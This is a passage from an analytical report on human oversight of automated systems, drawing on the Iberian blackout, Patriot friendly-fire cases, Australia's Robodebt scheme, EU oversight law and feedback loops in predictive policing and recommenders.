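The time available follows from a short calculation. The large generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe. Their rotation stores energy equal to perhaps H seconds of the grid's full output. If a share p of the generation disappears, the grid draws on this energy and the generators slow down. Because the stored energy depends on the square of their speed, the frequency f initially falls at a rate of

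f × p / (2H)

If a grid with an inertia constant (H) of four seconds loses 10% of its generation, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second. It drops from 50 to 49 hertz, where European grids start automatic load shedding, in 1.6 seconds. A person can choose in advance which districts to disconnect and at what frequency, but relays have to disconnect them.

On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike and the loss of several generators caused the frequency of Great Britain's grid to fall to 48.8 hertz. Relays automatically cut off about a million customers. This safeguard worked, and the rest of the grid kept running. All those customers had power again within about 45 minutes, but some passengers were stuck on trains for much longer.

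### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025. It was the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Operators from outside the affected countries led the panel, though it included people from the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

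| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The fault began | 10:30, with the first significant swings in voltage |
| People could have known | From 10:30, because operators could see the voltage |
| They knew | Shortly after noon, when oscillations required action |
| They acted | Between then and 12:32, by damping the oscillations |
| What stopped it | Nothing in Spain or Portugal, though the links to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21 |

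The grid collapsed because its voltage was too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage. The operators' measures damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on some lines, so the voltage rose.

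Many solar and wind plants could not respond to the rise in voltage because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 would absorb only 10 when it cut its output to 50, even if the grid needed it to absorb more. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

Operators could still connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. But they had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and had to switch each one by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says there wasn't enough time to connect the rest.

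Then the generators began to disconnect. Granada lost 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, Badajoz lost 727 at 12:33:16, and several provinces lost another 928 a second later. Together, these losses equaled about 8% of the demand Spain eventually lost, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. As Agora Energiewende explains, this raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect, in a positive feedback loop.

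Most of these disconnections were automatic and meant to protect equipment from high voltage. The panel found that many of the protective settings didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid. Spain also left little room before generators had to disconnect, because it allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. Modern Power Systems reports 435.4 kilovolts on the grid at the time of one disconnection, though the loss of generation may already have affected that reading.

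At 12:33:19 the frequency fell and automatic load shedding began. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the defence systems acted as planned but could not contain this kind of incident. They were built for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers eases a shortage, but it can also reduce the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel recommends adding protection against fast changes in voltage and making generators respond to them automatically. It found no single root cause, so automatic reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout.

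### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks approaching objects and its computer classifies them. Either the crew or the computer can then launch a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

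The British military inquiry into the Tornado allows a short timeline.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The fault began | Earlier in the flight or before it, when the aircraft's identification equipment probably failed |
| People could have known | During the approach, if the crew had had a fuller picture of the airspace |
| They knew | After the missile hit |
| They acted | Within about a minute of detecting the aircraft, by firing |
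| What stopped it | Nothing |

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were its target. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they depended on a radio link through another unit. The inquiry thought that knowing more about the wider situation would have helped them.

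The system required this crew's approval, and they made their decision in time, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer they were supposed to check. Requiring their approval did not give them an independent way to see the mistake, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on the Patriot in 2005. It found that the electronic identification system performed poorly, as earlier exercises had shown it would, and that air-defence units didn't share enough information. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic style of operation, which was suited to heavy missile attacks, and wanted operators to have more oversight and control. That makes sense for aircraft, since a crew can sometimes wait for another identification check, but it is harder with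 ballistic missiles because waiting a minute may mean being hit.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq, which made mistakes more likely. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If a classifier wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as hostile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew trained mainly to expect missiles would have little reason to suspect that nearly a third of its warnings were wrong.

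### Delay, missing information and faulty brakes

Delay best explains why oversight failed in the last seconds of the Flash Crash and the Iberian blackout. People could see prices falling and voltage rising, but no committee or control room could have responded fast enough, as the limits from control theory would predict. In Ohio and in the Tornado case, the overseers mainly lacked information. Knight's staff had both problems, because they missed a warning that arrived an hour and a half before the market opened, then misunderstood the fault while losses grew by the second.

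Faster human reactions would have helped less than better information beforehand. Knight's staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening bell, and FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first line failure and the cascade. In Spain the voltage had been unsteady for two hours, but operators also needed equipment that could respond within seconds.

The automatic brakes had mixed results. The futures pause probably worked, and Knight suffered from having no brake on its router. Ohio lacked automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded would very likely have confined the blackout to the Cleveland and Akron area. Relays in 2003 and generator protection in 2025 made the blackouts worse because they protected individual lines or power stations by disconnecting them, which shifted the strain to their neighbours.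 The brakes meant to protect Spain's whole grid measured frequency, but the immediate danger was voltage.

An automatic halt in a market also has to be triggered by the right measure. Halts triggered by falling prices would have been an unreliable defence against Knight's error, because the router was both buying and selling, and many of the share prices moved only a little. A limit on the firm's total position would have caught the error.

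Inquiries leave out the many days on which such systems ran safely, so base rates have to come from other records, which are patchy. Before March 2020, the American market-wide trading halt had operated only once, in October 1997. ENTSO-E knows of no earlier European blackout caused by a cascade of high voltage, though this is little evidence of how close the grid had come to one. For the Patriot, the rate of friendly fire depends heavily on the denominator. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Patriots fired on 11 occasions, nine times at missiles and twice at those aircraft, so the target was friendly in 18% of engagements.

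## Automated decisions too numerous to check, and laws that require a human check

A welfare office can usually take weeks over a decision without harming anyone, but it may have hundreds of thousands of decisions to make and too few people to check them. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a computer to claim debts from welfare recipients, in most cases without an official looking at the file first. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a royal commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her overview, which is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

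### How averaging produced debts

Australian law set a recipient's benefit for each fortnight by what she earned in that fortnight. She declared these earnings herself. The tax office knew only the total that each employer reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt used this total to look for undeclared income:

1. A computer compares the employer's figure with the earnings the recipient declared.
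2. If they differ, the Department of Human Services sends her a letter asking her to explain the difference online.
3. If she doesn't reply, can't explain the difference or simply confirms the employer's figure, the computer spreads that figure evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period.
4. For each fortnight in which the average exceeds what she could earn on full benefit, the computer assumes an overpayment and adds it to her debt.

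Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully declares no earnings and receives a $500 benefit each time. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the computer calculates from that average that she should have received only $50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, she gets a bill for 13 × $450 = $5,850 plus a 10% penalty, a total of $6,435.

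Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

### Moving the check to the recipient

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two figures only started an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers picked the 20,000 or so files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

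Robodebt removed this step. The department had found 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and at 20,000 a year its officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were expected to come from Robodebt, and they depended on keeping officials out of the process.

In effect, the department made recipients do the checking. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. Some of the others had moved, and the letters went to their old addresses.

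In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It then had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, which offset part of the work it had tried to save.

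### Why complaints did not correct it

The government had warnings from the beginning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave their own department the earliest ones.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to the cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The press and a national welfare council reported false debts | A pause in January 2017 for improvements, after which the scheme resumed |
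| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal had cancelled several averaged debts | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November 2019 |

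The practice ended almost three years after the first wave of complaints. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

Part of the problem was that the system gave an averaged debt to anyone who didn't reply, whether they had no explanation or had never seen the letter. The department could have treated a high rate of non-response as a sign that its letters weren't working.

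Complaints that succeeded also changed very little. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so the department could correct one person's debt without anyone else learning why it was wrong. In 2019 it tried to do the same in a court case by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero, in the hope of ending the proceedings. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses many cases to redesign the system. The tribunal provided something like real-time oversight, although it acted late, and the department ignored what its rulings implied about every other averaged debt.

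The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have overseen the system as a whole, but officials gave him a false account of why the department had stopped asking for a change in the law. In April 2017 he concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled him, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

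The department had far too few staff to check every Robodebt case, but lawyers saw the problem in 2014 by reading a description of the one rule that produced all the debts. When every decision follows from a simple rule, an overseer can check the rule instead of the cases, but may have to rely on the cases when the decisions come from a statistical model that combines thousands of variables.

### Allegations of twenty-second approvals

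If a person must check every case, the time for each one shrinks as the number of cases rises. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. The Guardian also reported their accounts. The officers said that a system called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male.

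The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Outsiders can't easily verify accounts from anonymous officers, but the army's answer doesn't establish how long the examinations took. A rule may require an independent examination and still leave an analyst twenty seconds for it. At that speed, one person could examine 37,000 names in 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at twenty minutes per name.

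According to the same officers, the army had checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's suggestions and found about 90% of them correct. A sample that size can estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list would have been wrong, but the sample could not show which ones.

### What a sample can find

If a share p of an office's decisions is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance that her sample contains at least one error is

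1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the reviewer checks only a small part of the decisions. If she can check 120 cases a day, as in the earlier example, it gives the following chances.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of an error among 120 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 70% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 11% | 2,995 |

The reviewer also has to recognise the error when she sees it. If she misses 30% of errors, as people did in the experiment on rare targets, the middle row's 70% chance of finding one falls to 57%.

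A check of a random sample can find no errors even when many decisions are wrong. If 2.5% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 120 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a day could therefore find no errors in its sample on a day when it made 250 wrong decisions.

Repeated sampling helps with rare errors, but slowly. If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 120 cases a day has a 91% chance of drawing at least one error within 20 working days. Over those 20 days, the office will have sent out about 200 wrong decisions.

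Sampling would probably have worked well on Robodebt. Even if only a tenth of the averaged debts had been wrong, a sample of 120 would have contained about twelve wrong debts. But the reviewer would have needed payslips or employers' records to find them, because every case would have passed if she had only repeated the computer's calculation.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the organisation relies on a contract or on agreement, it must at least let the person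 request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign every decision. Human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the computer's answer without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

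Courts have applied Article 22 to cases in which a person took part. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their role was much more than symbolic. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 may apply even if a loan officer signs off on the final decision.

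The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A regulator who sees only a reviewer's name on each file can't tell whether the review took two seconds or twenty minutes. The right to ask for human review also helps only people who know about the decision and respond to it, and most recipients in the Robodebt trials did not respond.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires human oversight, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The article's five paragraphs cover the following.

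| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Developers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 2 | The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The developer builds them in, specifies them for the user to carry out, or does both |
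| 4 | The system must reach its user in a form that gives overseers five abilities |
| 5 | Two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it |

The five abilities in paragraph 4, which apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, are:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions
- to remain aware of automation bias
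- to interpret the output correctly
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- to intervene, or to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

These abilities closely match the overseer's chain of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. The part about automation bias is probably the weakest, because teaching people about the bias did not reduce their errors of omission in the flight experiments.

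Most of Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. Only paragraph 5 requires approval before a decision can be acted on. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate. Where the rule applies, its value depends on the two people checking "separately", as it requires. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer and simply agrees adds no more protection than a second AI checker that makes the same mistakes as the first.

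Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give their overseers training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many cases one person may handle. A regulator could argue that someone responsible for 10,000 decisions a day can't oversee them effectively, but would have to make that argument for each system.

The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which covers systems that infer from the input they receive how to produce their outputs. Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26, a fixed rule that a person wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, because it covers any automated processing of personal data. The AI Act also excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like the one in the Israeli officers' allegations.

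Article 14 is law but doesn't bind anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Some papers from 2026 still give the old date.

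### Whether a required check makes matters worse

Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. All of them assume that people can oversee these algorithms, but Green argues from the evidence that people can't do what the policies ask. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a system by pointing to the official who reviews it, even if she almost never changes the outcome. According to Green, governments then adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, and vendors and agencies can avoid accountability for the harm.

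The experiments on automation bias support much of Green's claim about human ability, but whether it holds depends on the overseer's caseload and information. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who have many cases and little time. Australia's compliance officers, by contrast, had a selected caseload and could demand records from employers. The Royal Commission's account suggests that they prevented many of the false debts that appeared after the department removed the officers. This is evidence that some human checks work, and it supports giving reviewers fewer cases and better information.

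Green's claim that oversight can legitimise a bad system is harder to test, because it requires showing that an agency would not have adopted the system without the promise of human review. Robodebt offers some support, since ministers used the Ombudsman's approval much as Green would predict. But the Ombudsman was an institution rather than an official signing off individual files, so institutional review can also make a bad system look legitimate.

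### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do so.

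A later case shows why blame can be hard to assign. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was at least partly to blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly, and an employer would expect lapses of attention given the experiments on monitoring.

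Robodebt fits Elish's account less well. Almost no officials were close to individual decisions, so the burden fell on recipients, who had to prove their innocence. The anti-corruption findings were against senior officials, but they came eleven years after the scheme began, so they would have done little to deter anyone while it was running.

### Justifying a system before using it

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. For example, an agency that plans to give reviewers two seconds per case would have to show experimentally that they can catch errors at that speed. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt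 the system.

Article 27 of the AI Act contains a weaker version of this duty. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. They must notify a regulator of the result, but they don't need the public's approval or experimental proof that the overseers can do the job.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, takes a position between Green's and the Act's. His office's guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), agrees with Green that common assumptions about overseers are often too optimistic, but it treats oversight as worth improving and describes practical measures for the organisations that build and use automated decision-making systems. The guidance creates no new duties.

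The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also concentrated on institutions. It recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It wanted the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention, so that individual complaints would serve as feedback. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government agreed only to consider a legal framework and a statutory auditor.

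Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, helped prompt the 2018 legal opinion with an early article on the legal faults of averaging. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he judges that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, although nobody has tested this. He thinks they do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

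A duty to justify a system also depends on officials describing it honestly. Australian officials had to justify Robodebt to the cabinet in 2015, but their proposal omitted averaging and claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that each proposal go to ministers with any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law.

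## Deployed models that change the data they learn from

Officials can misjudge an automated system if its decisions shape the records they use to check it. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to estimate where crime is likely. The police patrol those places and record the crimes they find, and the software learns from the new records. This loop takes months or years, so overseers have plenty of time to step in, but they may not see a need to because the new records look like independent evidence when they aren't.

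### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process with an urn. For a city with one officer and two districts, North and South, the urn holds a red ball for each past record from North and a black ball for each from South.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball and puts it back. A red ball sends her to North and a black one to South.
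2. She finds a crime with the same probability in either district, say 20%.
3. If she finds one, she adds a ball of that district's colour.

North starts with 30 records and South with 10, perhaps because the police used to patrol North more. North therefore gets 75% of the patrols and, on average, 75% of the new records. After 1,000 days there are about 200 new records, 150 from North and 50 from South. The totals are then 180 and 60, so North's share is still 75%. If the officer had chosen a district by coin toss each morning instead, each district would have gained about 100 records, and North's share would have fallen to 54%.

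The gap doesn't correct itself, because the expected share never changes. If North has a share p of the n balls, the next ball is red with probability p. The expected number of red balls is then np + p out of n + 1, which is still a share of p. Chance can move the share, but nothing pulls it back towards one half, and each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The share settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. If North starts with 30 records against 10, the chance that it ends up with less than half is about one in 1,900. With one record each, every final split is equally likely.

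If crime rates differ at all, even at 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, but this can take an extremely long time. At those rates, if both districts started with equal records, the lower-crime district's records would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the other district held 90% of the total. Deleting old records speeds up the shift. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, where each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, the urn model was sending every patrol to the higher-crime district within 1,000 days.

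Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they can come from places without patrols. The busier of two Oakland districts had 56.7% of the estimated crime. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the model's formula gives that district about 60% of the patrols, a fairly small error. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

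The evidence on who is harmed by these feedback loops is mixed, and much of it comes from simulations. An earlier Oakland study found a bias against Black neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) did not find that pattern in Baltimore. In its simulations, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than sending officers to known hotspots, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

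### Discarding records to correct the picture

Ensign and colleagues propose randomly discarding records that officers discover, each with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. North, with 75% of the patrols, would keep a quarter of its 150 new records, and South, with 25%, would keep three-quarters of its 50. Each district would therefore keep 37.5 records on average, which correctly indicates equal crime. The police can do this without altering the software, and when it was done in the simulations, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the right ratio.

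The correction discards 125 of the 200 new records, so the model learns more slowly. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it needs some patrols in every district. If a department always sends its officers to the top-ranked district, it has no discoveries from the other district to weight more heavily.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory addresses whether the bank's model will stabilize if the bank keeps retraining it on the results.

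The answer depends on the sensitivity ε, which limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two versions of a model have parameters a distance d apart, the data they lead to can differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

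ε < γ/β

Here γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best parameters, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio acts like the gain of a feedback loop.

Suppose the bank predicts one default rate for all its customers, and the actual rate is 5% plus ε times the prediction. With squared error, γ/β is 1.

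| Round of retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 26.8% |

In the middle column, the prediction settles at 10%. The bank then sees the default rate it predicted and has no reason to suspect a problem, although its own interest rates cause half of the defaults. In the last column, the prediction keeps rising.

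When the condition fails, retraining may also swing back and forth indefinitely. Suppose a navigation service diverts drivers whenever it predicts a jam on a bridge. The diversion prevents the jam, so the retrained model predicts a clear road, and drivers return and cause a jam. When behaviour changes this abruptly, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes are common in practice, because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

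A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error, when each model is tested on the data its own use produces. Another model would do better once the bank had used it for a while, but the current data don't show this.

### A bedtime campaign on a video platform

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

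The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.2% higher. The effect on total use fell to about 1% and was indistinguishable from zero after the sixth week. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The campaign had no measurable effect on watching live streams, which it did not target.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated users' appetite for celebrity videos and learned of it from their response to the clips. For eight weeks after the boost ended, the feed showed more videos about games and anime and fewer about books. But Luo and colleagues infer the retraining from these changes and did not observe it directly. Celebrity entertainment's share of the feed rose by only 0.6% in those weeks, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned about celebrities.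 Some users may instead have got into the habit of staying up and seen whatever the platform shows at that hour. If Luo and colleagues are right, the platform tried to correct its users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from their responses in a way that made the behaviour worse.

A review of earlier research on recommenders found mixed results. Some studies found that recommenders narrow what people watch, others found that they help people discover niche material, and recent large experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the recommender is designed.

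### Experiments that leak

Companies usually test a new algorithm by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. This comparison can mislead if the new and old algorithms learn from the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) examines a trial in which a large recommender promoted recent material in some countries. People in the other countries also turned to recent material, especially where tastes were similar to those in the countries with the promotion. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is not fully rigorous.

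*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows mathematically that the worse of two algorithms can win a test in which both learn from the same data. An algorithm that only recommends what has done best so far may never discover a better video. In a shared test, it benefits from the discoveries of a second algorithm that tries unfamiliar videos, while the second algorithm's users sit through the failures. Once the company gives the apparent winner to everyone, the discoveries stop. Li and colleagues suggest watching overall results as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. If results get worse, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

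The bias can also favour the existing algorithm. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that a new algorithm may do badly in a small trial because users, creators and the training data have all adapted to the existing one.

### Language models trained on earlier models' output

Developers also train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in 1,000, and a new model learns from 1,000 texts by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the new model can't learn the phrase from them, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

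Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, and it typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data. Models lose rare material first, and an average quality score may hardly change because that material contributes so little to it.

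Keeping the original texts in every training set would stop the phrase from vanishing. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. Researchers dispute whether this works indefinitely. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one study in which the error levelled off and another that argues accumulation only delays the collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that attribute the most severe results to strong assumptions and predict milder effects in realistic training.

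### The price of data the model did not influence

An ordinary accuracy check compares a model's predictions with the outcomes that follow. In the urn example, the records predict that 75% of discoveries will come from North, and 75% do, so this check does not reveal the mistake. To find it, the overseer needs some data from patrols assigned without using the records.

A lender never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid, so it normally tests its model on accepted customers. To collect the missing data, a lender called Monedo approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. When given one good and one bad applicant from the random loans, the model picked out the bad one about 80% of the time. The test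 on accepted customers overstated this figure by about 12 percentage points.

Correcting the training data helped only modestly, with the best method raising the 80% to 82%. Correcting the test was more useful. Kozodoi and colleagues added rejected applicants to it, with estimates of how likely each was to default, which cut the 12-point error to about one point. Without the random loans, nobody could have confirmed that the corrected test was more accurate.

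The random loans were expensive because 66% of them failed instead of 39%, which added about 530 bad loans to the sample. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at about 17% interest, and in their middle case the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. On those assumptions, each extra bad loan costs about $220, and all of them together cost about $117,000. They estimate that better testing could add about $29 of profit per loan. If random loans brought the same benefit, they would pay for themselves after about 4,000 further loans. This leaves out the harm to people who took on debts they couldn't repay.

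The main drawback of keeping data separate between two recommender algorithms is that each has less to learn from. The company also has to train and store separate models for every test. *BAFF* (2026) describes the same dilemma in online advertising, where only the winning bid produces a record. Separating the records avoids the bias in shared ones but leaves too few. A held-out region also has to stay out of the shared training data, or it will drift along with the other regions.

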